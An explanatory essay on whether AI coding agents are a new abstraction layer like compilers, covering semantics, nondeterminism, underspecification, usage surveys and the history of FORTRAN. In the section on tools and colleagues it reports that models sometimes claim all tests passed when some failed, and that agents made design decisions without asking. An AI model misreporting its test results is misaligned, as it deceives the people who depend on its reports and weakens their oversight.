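# Are AI coding agents a new abstraction layer like compilers?

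## Compilers, coding agents and the claim that one resembles the other

A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes in a language such as C or Fortran, into a lower-level form, usually the machine code that a processor runs. A coding agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop, editing files, running programs and reading the results, to carry out a request written in ordinary language. Compilers date from the 1950s, and most working programmers never look at the output of the ones they use. Many programmers now say that coding agents are the next step after compilers, and that people will stop reading the code agents write just as they stopped reading compiler output. Others reply that a compiler translates a defined language faithfully, while an agent guesses at what an imprecise request means and may guess differently each time.

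### From an intention to a processor

An abstraction layer lets people build and reason without thinking about the level beneath it. Reuven Lerner (2026), in *AI is programming's next abstraction. What should we teach?*, gives the example of a traffic planner who wants to replace a traffic light with a roundabout. The planner treats each car as a single unit, and would never get to thinking about traffic if they had to keep every car's parts and processes in mind.

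Programming has a stack of such layers, with what a person wants at the top, followed by source code, assembly language (a readable notation for the processor's own instructions), machine code and the circuits. Lerner, who has taught programming for more than thirty years, describes the history of computing as a move up this stack. The first computers had no software, so people had to cut wires and solder parts to change what one did. Then programmers wrote in bits, then in assembly, then in languages such as Fortran and C, and later in Python, which manages memory for them.

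Here is a small function in C that splits a sum of money, in whole cents, among some number of people:

```c
int share(int total, int people) {
    return total / people;
}
```

A compiler handles it in roughly four steps. It parses the text, which means that it breaks the text into names and symbols and builds a tree from them: a function of two whole numbers that returns the result of a division. It checks the tree against the rules of the language. Had the programmer typed `peple`, compilation would stop there with an error, since no such name exists. It then transforms the program into an equivalent but cheaper one where it can. (Division by 4, for instance, becomes a shift of the binary digits two places to the right, plus a small correction for negative numbers, because processors shift faster than they divide.) This function leaves little to improve. Last, the compiler emits the lower-level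 code. For an ordinary Intel or AMD processor running Linux, that is typically:

```
share:
    mov  eax, edi    ; copy total into eax
    cdq              ; extend its sign into edx
    idiv esi         ; divide by people; the quotient lands in eax
    ret              ; go back to the caller
```

`eax`, `edx`, `edi` and `esi` are registers, small storage slots in the processor. Another program, the assembler, turns the four instructions into six bytes of machine code. The C programmer didn't choose the registers and can work for years without knowing they exist.

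The programmer does need to know the semantics of C, the rules that define which behaviours a program may have. Under those rules, `share(7, 2)` is 3 and `share(-7, 2)` is −3, not −4, because C drops the fraction when it divides integers. A compiler whose output gave −4 would have a bug, and anyone could prove it from the published standard. The rules leave some behaviour undefined, including division by zero, so a compiler may assume that a program never divides by zero. On the processor above, `idiv` with a zero divisor raises a fault, and Linux normally kills the program.

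Compilers are also generally deterministic, meaning that they give the same output for the same input as long as the version and settings don't change. The trade-off is that, as Zhang (2025) points out in *(Verifiable) AI is a Compiler*, a compiler accepts only programs that describe precisely how to do the computation. A C++ programmer cannot just ask for the hundredth Fibonacci number, but has to spell out the steps and memory updates that produce it.

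### How an agent produces code

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a word, part of a word, a bracket. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T, the "temperature", controls how evenly the probability spreads. The software then samples one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model computes new scores for the longer text, and the cycle repeats.

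Suppose the text so far ends in `if (people == 0) return` and the model gives a probability of 50 per cent to `0`, 30 per cent to a minus sign, which would begin `-1`, and the rest to other tokens (the figures are invented). About half of all runs will then continue with `0` and about three in ten with a negative number. Every later token depends on the one chosen here, so a single draw can change the rest of the function, its comments and its tests. Lowering the temperature T towards zero gives nearly all the probability to the top-scoring token, though a commercial service may return different answers even then.

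A model alone only produces text. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines coding agents as systems in which a model writes code that tools then compile, run or test in a loop. Some of the model's text forms a command, such as to open a file or run the tests. The surrounding software executes the command and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent working on `share` would typically search the project for the function, read the files that call it, make an edit, compile, and run the tests. If a test fails, the software appends the error message too, and the agent makes another edit.

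*The Factory Model* (Osmani, 2026) describes agents that take a written task and work on it for hours, sometimes days. They install the libraries they need, write tests, run into failures, look for solutions online, fix the code and test again. The developer comes back to logs and a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Osmani contrasts these agents with earlier autocomplete tools, which finished a programmer's line, and earlier assistants, which wrote longer passages while the programmer watched every step.

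### One request, several programs

Now somebody asks the agent to "add error handling to this function". The obvious error is a division by zero. One reasonable result is this:

```c
int share(int total, int people) {
    if (people == 0) return 0;
    return total / people;
}
```

Another prints a message and stops the program:

```c
int share(int total, int people) {
    if (people == 0) {
        fprintf(stderr, "share: no people\n");
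        exit(EXIT_FAILURE);
    }
    return total / people;
}
```

A third reports success or failure separately from the answer:

```c
bool share(int total, int people, int *result) {
    if (people == 0) return false;
    *result = total / people;
    return true;
}
```

Returning 0 is fine for a figure on a dashboard but dangerous in a payroll system, because 0 looks like a real answer and nobody learns that something went wrong. Stopping the program suits a script that one person runs by hand, but would be a disaster on a server with a thousand users connected. The version with `bool` avoids both problems, but all the other code that calls `share` now has to change. None of these versions handles a negative number of people, which could be an error depending on what the function is for.

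The request is underspecified because many programs with different behaviour would satisfy it. A human programmer would face the same choice and might ask which behaviour was wanted. A specification settles the choice by stating, in ordinary or formal language, what the program must do. For example, "If `people` is zero or negative, return false and leave the result unchanged" rules out all three versions above. The last one fails only because it lets negative numbers through.

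Someone also has to check whether the code meets the specification. This requires an oracle, which is any means of deciding whether a program's behaviour is right, such as a test suite, a reference program known to be correct, or a proof checker. Some oracles catch many more errors than others. If the project's only test checks that `share(10, 2)` returns 5, the version that returns 0 for `share(10, 0)` and the version that stops the program both pass. If a second test requires `share(10, 0)` to return 0, only the first version passes, and whoever wrote that test has made the decision that the request left open.

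Real requests leave much more open than this. In *Agentic Coding* (2026), Michael Rizvi-Martel, an AI researcher who works with Anthropic's agent Claude Code, describes asking for a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that learns to copy sequences. That short request produces code that runs, but with design choices Rizvi-Martel would probably reject, for example in how the network represents the position of each item. The request that works specifies the architecture, the position scheme, four layers, a width of 256, which part of the output counts towards the training score, and sequence lengths of 1 to 20 for training and 21 to 40 for evaluation. With those details, the agent gets it right "almost every time", and Rizvi-Martel leaves the matrices and the data loading to it. Rizvi-Martel concludes that the abstraction covers the implementation but not the design.

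### The claim, in two forms

The comparison with compilers is older than today's agents. In January 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted that "the hottest new programming language is English", and Keles, a blogger whose view on the question has shifted back and forth, traces the argument to that remark. Vivek Haldar's essay *LLMs are compilers* quotes the post and takes the idea quite literally. It argues that a language model turns English into C or Java just as a C compiler turns C into assembly, so high-level code is becoming an output, as assembly did before it.

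Haldar's evidence came from the tools available at the time. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had solved half of a set of introductory programming problems from the original problem text, and 60 per cent of the rest after changes to the wording alone, for a total of 80 per cent. Developers who got wrong code from such tools tended to reword the prompt or write the code from scratch rather than debug it. Haldar acknowledged that Copilot still made mistakes, but predicted that models would eventually be as reliable as compilers.

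In its first form, the claim is that agents do the same job as compilers, translating from a higher level to a lower one. It relies on a broad definition of a compiler, which Haldar makes explicit in *Metaphors for thinking about LLMs*. Compilers in the most general sense translate one language into another, so a program that takes English and emits Python could qualify. Fisler, Krishnamurthi and Littman (2026), three computer scientists at Brown University, write in *Teaching Novice Computing and Programming in the Agentic AI Era* that an agent is "clearly" a compiler from natural language to running code, though a "flaky" one. They want introductory courses to teach students to take responsibility for what they make with agents, which means teaching specification much earlier than universities do now.

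The second form of the claim is that people's doubts about agents today repeat programmers' doubts about the first compilers in the 1950s. It usually comes with a prediction that the new doubts will fade as the old ones did. Haldar, in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, calls the present debate "of exactly the same shape" as the old one. Anil Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, remembers programmers who at first checked the assembly their tools produced, then learned to trust the system and stopped looking. Dash thinks that pattern may be repeating. He describes a way of working in which nobody directing the work reads the code. The team writes the specifications, keeps the agents supplied with context, pays for enough redundant attempts to absorb the failures, and enforces tests, with a named person enforcing some of them and answering for the result.

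Most proponents mix the two. Rizvi-Martel treats natural language as the newest layer in the stack and compares resistance to agents with the resistance to compilers. Rizvi-Martel also concedes that agents, unlike every earlier layer, are random by nature, so each run is "a new roll of the dice". Lerner describes AI as the latest step in more than seventy years of rising abstraction, and reports coding with it for about a year without defining any data structures or database schemas. Osmani attributes a similar view to the software engineer Grady Booch, that the developer's job is moving from writing instructions to stating intent.

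Either form of the claim could be true without the other. Agents might work nothing like compilers, and programmers might still stop reading the code. Or an agent might really be a kind of translator, and today's critics might still have complaints that nobody had reason to make in 1955. The objections differ accordingly. Some are about the meaning of words, as when Mark Seemann (2026) writes in *Is AI the next layer of abstraction?* that the answer depends on how one defines "abstraction". The most common objection is that models, unlike compilers, are not deterministic. Haldar replies in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that the analogy was about a step up in abstraction and never meant that models share every trait of compilers.

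### How much code agents write

In *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey by the programming-tool maker JetBrains, more than 15,000 professional developers estimated between May and July 2026 how they had produced the previous month's code. On average, they attributed about 47 per cent to agents alone, 38 per cent to themselves with some AI help and 27 per cent to themselves without any. (The total exceeds 100 because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.) The shares varied widely among developers. About 22 per cent left more than four fifths of their code to agents, while developers who work mainly in C and C++ still wrote 38 per cent by hand.

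Platform records support this. More than 40 per cent of the pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2026 started as an agent's draft, up from 17 per cent in March, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. GitHub counts pull requests, not lines of code, and includes only the agents it can detect. Both sets of figures record who drafted the code but not who read it. Rojas notes that an agent's pull request still goes through the same review and merge process as any other. Engineers also had to approve the AI-generated code at Google, which made up 75 per cent of the company's new code by April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

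## Arguments over what makes an abstraction layer

The two sides of this debate disagree about why programmers can trust compiler output without reading it. Some think it is because a compiler always gives the same output for the same input. Others think it is because a programming language has a published definition of what its code means, or because a program leaves far less open to interpretation than a request in English does. Each answer implies a different test for whether agents are an abstraction layer.

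Computer scientists have a narrower idea of abstraction than most people. *Towards Critical Abstraction for Software* (Chung, Hayatpur and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual kind as designing a new representation that people can use without knowing what lies beneath it. The representation has a set of symbols and a formal grammar for combining them. Requests in English have no such grammar. But Chung and colleagues also mention the "Law of Leaky Abstractions", which holds that any non-trivial abstraction exposes some of what it should hide. The C function `share` leaks in this way when `people` is zero, because what happens next depends on the processor.

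### Determinism

Martin Fowler, chief scientist at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, wrote in June 2025 in *LLMs bring new nature of abstraction* that language models would change software development about as much as the first high-level languages did. He saw one large difference, in repeatability. A blog post about the essay, *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, quotes him as saying that he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get exactly the same bugs, but he can't store a prompt in git, the usual system for keeping versions of code, and expect the same behaviour each time. Fowler credits a colleague, Birgitta Böckeler, with observing that programmers are "moving sideways into non-determinism" as well as up in abstraction.

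In *I still care about the code* (2025), Böckeler contrasts models, which she calls "inferrers", with compilers, which take structured input and give repeatable output. She grants that people might constrain a model until it almost always produces the same output. But she suspects that the input would then no longer be free natural language, and the model would have lost what made it valuable.

Seemann makes a stricter version of this argument. He says programming layers stack because each one has a precise meaning in terms of the layer below, which requires at least that the translation between them be well-defined and deterministic. A model's translation is neither, so in his view writing prompts doesn't add a layer in the sense programmers have used until now. He takes the demand for precision from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in 1972 that the purpose of abstracting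 is to "create a new semantic level in which one can be absolutely precise". Seemann also allows a looser definition, under which agents would qualify because a layer is anything that lets people do more with less.

Dijkstra's sentence supports only half of this, because it is about the level at which people work. A C programmer can say exactly what `share(-7, 2)` should return, whichever registers the compiler uses. Seemann himself notes that C leaves some features unspecified and Haskell is vague about its basic integer type, exceptions to precision that most programmers accept. Both languages are still considered abstractions. So a layer can be imprecise in places, and the demand for determinism provides no way to judge how much imprecision is too much.

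### What the source allows

The programmer Isaac van Doren also rejects the comparison with compilers, but argues in *Nondeterminism's not the problem* that determinism is irrelevant to it. A compiler that chose registers at random would produce different machine code on almost every run, but the programs would behave as before, so nobody would have a new reason to read the output. Even if a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, its code would need as much checking as any other model's.

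It is easy to make a language model's output repeatable, or nearly so. Van Doren wrote a script that asks a small Llama model for a one-sentence story at temperature zero, with a fixed random seed, and with neither setting. Across two runs, the first two requests each returned the same story both times and the third changed, though neither setting guarantees repeatability. On this view, compilers and language models differ because "programming languages have semantics; prompts don't". The Java specification is 892 pages long, and if a Java program behaves in a way it rules out, the Java tools have a bug that someone can fix.

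Compiler researchers have an exact version of this idea. Take a source program S and the compiled code C. An observable behaviour is what someone outside could record about a run: its input and output, and whether it finishes, goes on forever or crashes. Let B(S) be the set of behaviours that the language's rules allow for S, and B(C) the set that the compiled code can show. The compiler has preserved the meaning of S if

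B(C) ⊆ B(S)

In words, the compiled program does only things that the source allows. The set notation follows *Mechanized semantics* (2010), and *Denotation-based Compositional Compiler Verification* (2024) describes this kind of definition as ubiquitous in the field. One might expect the two sets to be equal. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, a paper on the proof-checked C compiler CompCert, explains why that would be too strict. Some source programs allow several behaviours, and a compiler needs to deliver only one of them. For example:

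```c
int a(void) { printf("a"); return 1; }
int b(void) { printf("b"); return 2; }
int sum(void) { return a() + b(); }
```

C doesn't fix which of the two calls comes first, so a call to `sum` may print `ab` or `ba`, and B(S) contains both. A compiler is correct if its code always prints `ab` or always prints `ba`. It would also be correct if it chose the order at random each time it compiled the program, even though a user could see the difference. A compiler whose code printed `aa` would be wrong, even if the code did so every time. This example is stronger than the one with random registers because users can see the order of printing but not the registers.

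Leroy applies the rule only to safe programs, meaning those in which no allowed behaviour counts as "going wrong". A call to `share` with zero people does go wrong, so the rule requires nothing of the compiler in that case. This lets a compiler delete a division whose result is never used, even if that division would have crashed the program. The machine can also do things that the source language doesn't describe, such as running out of memory. For these cases, *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) defines correctness relative to the researcher's statement of which machine behaviours correspond to which source behaviours.

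For the request "add error handling to this function", no document defines B(S), so the subset test can't be applied. If the agent returns 0 and the person wanted an error message, the person can't point to a rule that the agent broke. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of research on language models and compilers, calls a model that turns English into code "the ultimate compiler front-end". A compiler's front end rejects a misspelling like `peple` because it breaks the language's rules. English has no such rules to check a request against, and a model will often produce a program even when the request is too vague for any programmer to act on.

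Crossing the two properties gives four cases:

| | The source has defined semantics | The source has no defined semantics |
|---|---|---|
| **Same output every time** | An ordinary C compiler, with its version and settings fixed | A model made repeatable with a fixed seed, given a request in English |
| **Output varies at random** | A C compiler that picks registers at random | A coding agent in normal use, given a request in English |

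A programmer can skip reading the output in both left-hand cells if the compiler works. In the right-hand column, fixing the seed gives the programmer no new reason to trust the output.

Real cases are less clear-cut than the table, because semantics can be defined more or less precisely. The C standard leaves the behavior of some programs undefined, while some English requests are exact. Leroy gives "print a prime number" as an example of a specification. A program that prints 7 meets it, as does one that prints 11, and anyone can check this because mathematics defines "prime", whereas "error handling" has no similar definition.

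An agent can also move to the left-hand column. In the experimental language *Djinnlang* (2026), a model writes the implementation, but an unambiguous specification and a separate verifier leave it no choice about what the program means. Van Doren anticipates this approach but doubts its value, arguing that a prompt with semantics starts to look like a programming language and that the result might be a "very slow, unpredictable, expensive compiler that sometimes fails". This goes a little too far, because defining a right answer can take far fewer words than computing one. For example, "the same numbers in ascending order" is much shorter than a fast sorting program. A language for writing such definitions could be both precise and higher-level than C.

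### A model that never makes mistakes

Keles assumes, for the sake of argument, that a model never calls a function that doesn't exist and always writes code that does what the request says. If someone asks it for a note-taking app, it could reasonably produce something like Notion, Evernote or Apple Notes, or something new. The model still has to decide how to store the data, how to handle errors, how much security to provide and which operations should be fast. The person may learn about those choices only later, when one of them turns out to be wrong for their purpose.

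Keles points out that higher-level languages have always taken control away from programmers, and would be of little use otherwise. A Python programmer, for example, gives up deciding when to free memory. But the language's definition limits what can happen as a result, and nothing comparable limits what an agent can produce from a request in English.

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) provides notation that helps locate the difference. I(d) is the set of programs that are feasible interpretations of a task description d, and P\* is the program the user wants. Keles's perfect model always returns some program P in I(d), but the description does not ensure that P is P\*.

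A compiler also selects from a set, but a C programmer has, in effect, agreed to every behaviour in B(S). The rules are public, so a programmer who needs `a` to print before `b` can put the two calls in separate statements. Someone who asks an agent for a note-taking app hasn't agreed to every possible note-taking app. Most of the open choices, such as variable names, won't matter to them, but they can't easily tell in advance which ones will.

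The user may not have a P\* in mind at all, which makes the problem harder, although Keles's argument doesn't depend on it. In *Conversation* (Joshi and Fowler, 2025), Unmesh Joshi, an engineer at Thoughtworks, argues that the first specification is at best a hypothesis, because programmers work out what they want partly by writing code. A longer prompt can't include decisions that nobody has made yet. Joshi thinks models help at this stage by quickly showing several alternatives, but he wants the programmer to keep control until the main concepts have settled.

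### Four problems called nondeterminism

People who complain that models are nondeterministic may mean any of four problems, and fixing one may not fix the others.

The word best fits variation between runs. Two runs of the same request about `share` might produce one version that returns 0 and another that stops the program. Often the versions differ only in names and layout, which is harmless. A fixed seed removes most of this variation, and storing the generated code removes all of it for that program.

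Sensitivity to wording is different, because here the input changes, though in a way that shouldn't matter. Renaming a local variable throughout a C function leaves its behaviour alone, and the rules of C guarantee it. Nobody guarantees that "add error handling" and "handle the errors" will lead to the same program. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, measure this as the distance from a request t to the nearest rewording x on which the model fails:

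Δ(t) = min { ‖x, t‖ : the model fails on x }

Here ‖x, t‖ is some measure of how far apart the two wordings are, and the model fails when its behaviour differs enough from its behaviour on t. A small Δ means that a slight rephrasing can make the model fail. The four models tested, including Codex and Llama 2, were less robust on complex tasks and on advanced topics such as multi-threading, but they are several generations old. *Code Roulette* (2025) found that typos, synonyms and paraphrases can all change the code a model writes. It compared the structure of the code rather than its behaviour, so some of those changes may have made no difference to a user.

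Sensitivity to wording is not always harmful. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) lists 54 instances in which a less precise description of a programming-contest problem turned a wrong answer from Claude Sonnet 4 into a right one. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) tries to exploit this effect by rewriting prompts systematically. Fixing the seed does not remove the sensitivity, since a model can respond the same way each time to one wording and still respond differently to another. Comparing the results of several wordings will at least expose it. An agreed vocabulary may also help. Joshi and Fowler say that once a team has settled what it means by terms such as "controller" or "repository", the model no longer has to infer what they mean.

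The problem Keles raises is underspecification, which is easy to mistake for variation between runs. If a request has several readings, one would expect a model to choose different ones in different runs. A user could then detect a vague request by asking repeatedly and comparing the programs. Fowler (2025), in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, recommends asking more than once for much this reason.

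Richter and Papadakis tested whether it works. They took short Python problems from a standard set called MBPP, in versions that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. For each problem, they sampled ten programs from each of three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B) and ran them on the same test inputs. All ten programs behaved identically on 50 to 73 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw. On 23 to 55 per cent of the flawed tasks, all ten behaved identically and were wrong, compared with 10 to 16 per cent when the model had the original descriptions.

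Even some original descriptions were vague. In one, the task was to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took this to mean the largest number every time, but the problem's tests checked for the largest whole number.

More samples would expose more of these cases, but slowly. Suppose that k samples all agree. With 95 per cent confidence, the chance that the next sample differs is then at most ε, where

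(1 − ε)^k = 0.05

With ten samples, ε is about 26 per cent, so a second reading that appears in a quarter of all answers could still have been missed. Reducing ε to 1 per cent takes about 300 samples per task. Richter and Papadakis put the cost of this at more than $391 for the 378 MBPP problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $1.30 for one sample per problem. If the model would never produce the other reading, more samples will not reveal it.

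Only someone who knows what the program is for can resolve underspecification, for instance by answering a question, writing a test or giving an example. In the same experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's single-attempt success rate fell by 36 to 67 percentage points on the flawed MBPP tasks, but by only 5 points on flawed versions of HumanEval, another set of Python problems, whose descriptions include sample inputs and outputs. When Richter and Papadakis had GPT-4.1-mini question a simulated user whenever its samples disagreed, its success rate on the ambiguous tasks rose from 36 to 51 per cent, still well below the 76 per cent it achieved with the original wording. On 23 per cent of those tasks, it asked no questions because its samples agreed on a wrong program.

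The models were from 2025 and answered a single prompt without access to the rest of a project, and other researchers had planted the flaws. The contradictory tasks were also rather unfair, since nobody could be sure which of two conflicting requirements to follow. But the result shows that a model can be consistent and still have misread the request.

The last of the four is plain error. The specification for `share` clearly requires it to return false when `people` is zero, but the generated code returns true. The remedy is to catch the mistake with an oracle and then repair it. In practice, plain error can be hard to tell from underspecification. Richter and Papadakis found consistent wrong answers on 18 to 32 per cent of tasks when they used original problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contests. They attribute the high rate partly to difficulty, which suggests that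 many of those answers were ordinary mistakes that the models repeated.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Haldar accepts that models are nondeterministic but argues that this does not matter, because all engineering combines unreliable components into reliable systems. He says computers already contain many unpredictable parts, and developers can handle models in the same way, with clear specifications, tests and feedback loops, some of which include a person.

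His three examples all vary in timing or method, but their results stay within a published contract, so they belong with the random-register compiler in the bottom left of the table. A garbage collector, which reclaims memory that a program has finished with, may run at almost any moment, but a correct one never takes memory that the program can still reach. A cache may or may not hold a given value, but if it works properly the program gets the right value either way. Just-in-time compilers choose which parts of a program to compile while it runs, and the subset rule applies to them as it does to any compiler.

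Two other examples fit his argument better. Programs that run several threads at once can give different results depending on which thread runs first, and programmers have to add locks and other devices to keep the results within bounds. Updates to outside libraries can change what a program does without warning, so teams often stay on one version, much as they might store the code an agent writes.

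The general principle is sound, but it depends on being able to recognise a failure. When a computer sends data over an unreliable network, each packet carries a checksum, a number calculated from its contents. The receiver recalculates the number, and if the two don't match, it discards the packet and the sender tries again. This works because the right packet is the one that was sent. Haldar says that running code and comparing the result with the intended outcome is an equally quick check for programming. That is a good answer for plain errors, but when the instructions are underspecified, there is no intended outcome on record to compare with.

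*End-to-end Arguments in System Design*, the classic paper that Haldar cites, argues that checks within a network can improve performance, but only the applications at the two ends can fully establish that, say, a file has arrived intact. When an agent writes a program, one of the ends is the person who wants it, so checks along the way can't fully establish that the program serves that person's purpose.

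Fowler finds a different precedent in structural engineering, where people build in tolerances for everything they can't measure. He writes that perhaps software engineers are about to do the same. But a beam 20 per cent stronger than it needs to be will withstand many kinds of unexpected problems, and a payroll program can't be given a general safety margin like that. If `share` returns 0 where it should report an error, the 0 is still wrong however carefully the rest of the program is written. Software engineers would have to get their margin from repeated checks, which take effort. Fowler (2026) writes in *Fragments* that the leading finding of a retreat on the future of software development, which Thoughtworks reported on in July 2026, was that verification had replaced code generation as the bottleneck. That finding is the attendees' impression, not a measurement, but it fits the idea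 that Haldar's method works and moves the effort to checking.

Böckeler gives a practical version of the same idea in *I still care about the code*. She weighs the impact of a failure, its probability and the chance of detecting it. When the impact would be high and detection is unlikely, she still cares about the code itself.

### Debugging, and code that stays put

Van Doren passes over a practical side of Fowler's remark about getting the same Fortran bugs a hundred times. To fix a bug, a programmer first needs to reproduce it. If a compiler chose registers at random, a C program that reads a variable before setting it might get a different value with every build, and the bug could appear in one build and vanish from the next. The compiler would still be correct, because C doesn't specify how such a program behaves, but to reproduce the bug, the programmer would want to know which random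 numbers the compiler had used. Van Doren's claim that determinism is "completely irrelevant" is true of whether the output deserves trust, but determinism does affect how easily people can repair it.

One reply is that developers can store the generated code. *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction* points out that when a developer commits code written by a model, the randomness ends at a step the developer can see. After that, `share` is an ordinary C function that compiles to the same thing every time. This answers Fowler's complaint, but it weakens the comparison with compilers. Compiler users keep the source and can throw the output away. A team that stores generated code has made it the source of record, and a person or an agent will have to read it whenever it needs changing. If the team keeps only the prompt and regenerates the code, the randomness returns, and old bugs may too.

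O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* reports the programmer Kevlin Henney's view that programmers need a "repository of determinism", a layer they can fall back on when they need certainty. Assembly programmers looked at the binary digits to see exactly what the machine was doing. With Fortran and C, the repository moved up to the source code, but it hasn't yet moved up to the prompt.

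Storing code also doesn't fix the agent. *llm coding*, an essay on programming with models, says that high-level languages won because compilers are completely dependable. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, disagrees, noting that all the major compilers have bugs. People rely on the way those bugs get fixed. A developer can find the faulty lines, correct them and add a test to keep the bug from returning, and everyone who installs the new version benefits. Nobody can yet trace a bad program to particular numbers inside a language model and adjust only those. A team can correct the code or add a warning to its agent's instructions, but the same mistake may turn up in the next program.

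### Tools, automation and colleagues

Seemann borrows another distinction from Rich Hickey, the creator of the programming language Clojure. In Hickey's terms, compilers are tools and models offer automation. A tool is predictable once somebody has mastered it. Automation may or may not be predictable, and users have to trust it to do what they intend rather than wield it themselves, which Seemann finds hard.

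The line between the two isn't very sharp. C programmers don't directly operate the part of the compiler that assigns registers, so by this definition it is automation too. People trust it easily because the rules of C limit what it can do to their programs.

Many objections to agents also apply to human programmers. A programmer given the same task twice may solve it differently each time, may misread it, and will fill its gaps with guesses. No document defines what a manager's request allows. Yet many managers never read the code their staff write, which is a problem for the view that only defined semantics let people ignore the level below. These managers rely on programmers having a track record, asking when something is unclear, and answering for the result. If people stop reading agents' code, they may do so for similar reasons, which have little to do with the history of compilers.

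Fowler grants that people have decent reason to compare a model with a junior colleague, but finds that models will report that all tests have passed when some have failed. He suggests that a junior engineer who did that would soon have to deal with the personnel department. Joshi, in the exchange with Fowler, says that people come to understand a solution by writing it and that reviewing code afterwards rarely gives them the same understanding. When a colleague writes the code, at least one person on the team gains that understanding. Most teams don't yet delegate to agents without review. *Agentic Programming*, a description of current practice on Fowler's site, says that people still review the code and the test results.

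Josh Bleecher Snyder's *Claude Is Not a Compiler* (2026) departs furthest from the compiler comparison. It describes software development as a chain from vision to strategy, product plan, coding plan, source code and finally binary. Every step involves decisions, and the compiler makes only those in the last one. Snyder thinks it was reasonable in early 2025, when people mostly used models to write small pieces of code, to wonder whether an agent was one more link just above the compiler, but now calls that a category error. An agent can discuss strategy, design a system, write the code and inspect the machine instructions without the meetings people would need to coordinate that work. Snyder considers this better than a compiler because good work often depends on crossing the layers. One example is the Empire State Building, whose builders settled the details of its steel cladding in a meeting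 that included the metalworkers.

If Snyder is right, the first form of the claim fails, since something that works at every level isn't itself a level. The usual conclusion then needs a new argument. People can ignore what lies beneath C because a compiler occupies one fixed place, with known rules above and below it. An agent that works on the strategy as well as the code makes more decisions, and more of them can go unnoticed. Snyder saw this when several agents each built a complete version of the same server. The agents asked questions at every level of detail, but a later comparison showed that they had made some important decisions without asking, and had made them differently from one another. Snyder recorded the decisions that proved to matter, then repeated the process twice before building the version to keep.

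## What the history of programming languages shows

Programmers of the 1950s left enough papers and recollections for us to check whether today's doubts about agents repeat their doubts about compilers. The fullest account is *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (Backus, 1981), by the leader of the IBM team that built FORTRAN. It describes years of scepticism followed by rapid adoption, which is the story that supporters of agents tell. But the sceptics it describes mostly worried that compiled programs would run slowly, whereas critics of agents mostly worry that agents will write incorrect programs.

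### What "automatic programming" meant in 1954

In 1954 people used the phrase "automatic programming" for almost anything that spared them from writing machine code. Some meant using short names instead of numbers for instructions and addresses, as an assembler allows. Others meant copying routines from a library and filling in the addresses. The most popular systems simulated a more convenient computer, with floating-point instructions that the real machine lacked.

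These systems slowed the machine down by a factor of five or ten. Most of the time went on floating-point arithmetic, so clumsy handling of loops made little difference. IBM's next large computer, the 704, had circuits that did floating-point arithmetic directly, about ten times faster, which left inefficiencies, as Backus put it, "nowhere to hide". As an invented example, suppose a program spends 90 seconds on arithmetic and 10 on loops, and a skilled programmer could halve the time for the loops. On the old machine, that saves 5 seconds out of 100. If the 704 cuts the arithmetic to 9 seconds and leaves the loops as they were, the same improvement saves 5 seconds out of 19.

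There was also a strong economic case for automatic programming. A computer centre's programmers usually cost at least as much as its computer, and debugging took between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. If the two costs were equal and debugging took half the computer's time, programming and debugging would consume 75 per cent of the budget, with 50 per cent going to programmers and 25 per cent to computer time for debugging. Backus expected this share to grow as computers got cheaper.

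### Doubts about speed

Backus's team thought FORTRAN's acceptance would be in serious danger if, in its first months, it turned an ordinary scientific program into machine code that ran only half as fast as a handwritten version. They therefore treated language design as the easy part and spent most of their effort on making the compiled code efficient. In late 1954 and early 1955, they gave five or six talks to customers who had ordered an IBM 704. The listeners were mostly sceptical, especially of the promise of efficient programs.

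Correctness usually came up as an argument for automatic programming. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957), which introduced the FORTRAN compiler, gives the aim as programs as good as those of human coders, "but without the errors". Alick Glennie, who wrote an early compiler for the Manchester Mark I in 1952, was impressed by "the certainty of gaining correct programmes", as quoted in Knuth and Trabb Pardo's *The Early Development of Programming Languages*. People constantly made mistakes when they copied and renumbered machine instructions by hand, and a machine could do that work without errors.

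Some people did worry about correctness. J. Halcombe Laning, who built an algebraic compiler at MIT with Niel Zierler, later recalled living in fear that someone would write a reasonable formula that his system would analyse incorrectly. Haldar also says that many assembly programmers felt uneasy about giving up control and asked how they could trust code they hadn't written at the machine level. But he quotes nobody from the period on this, and he attributes part of the unease to concerns about efficiency.

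Many programmers now say that typing code was never the hard part of their job. The computer scientist Stanley Gill raised a similar objection in 1953, when Glennie described his system at a meeting. Gill replied that programmers could write the machine instructions for a formula easily enough themselves. Knuth and Trabb Pardo think he was right at the time. Programmers also had to keep every number within the machine's range, move data between two kinds of storage and work around hardware faults, so writing the instructions was often the simplest part of the job.

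The resistance also had something to do with status. Backus's *Programming in America in the 1950s* describes the programmers of the time as a "priesthood" that welcomed help with clerical drudgery but scorned any plan to let outsiders program. Some even opposed letting people enter numbers in decimal.

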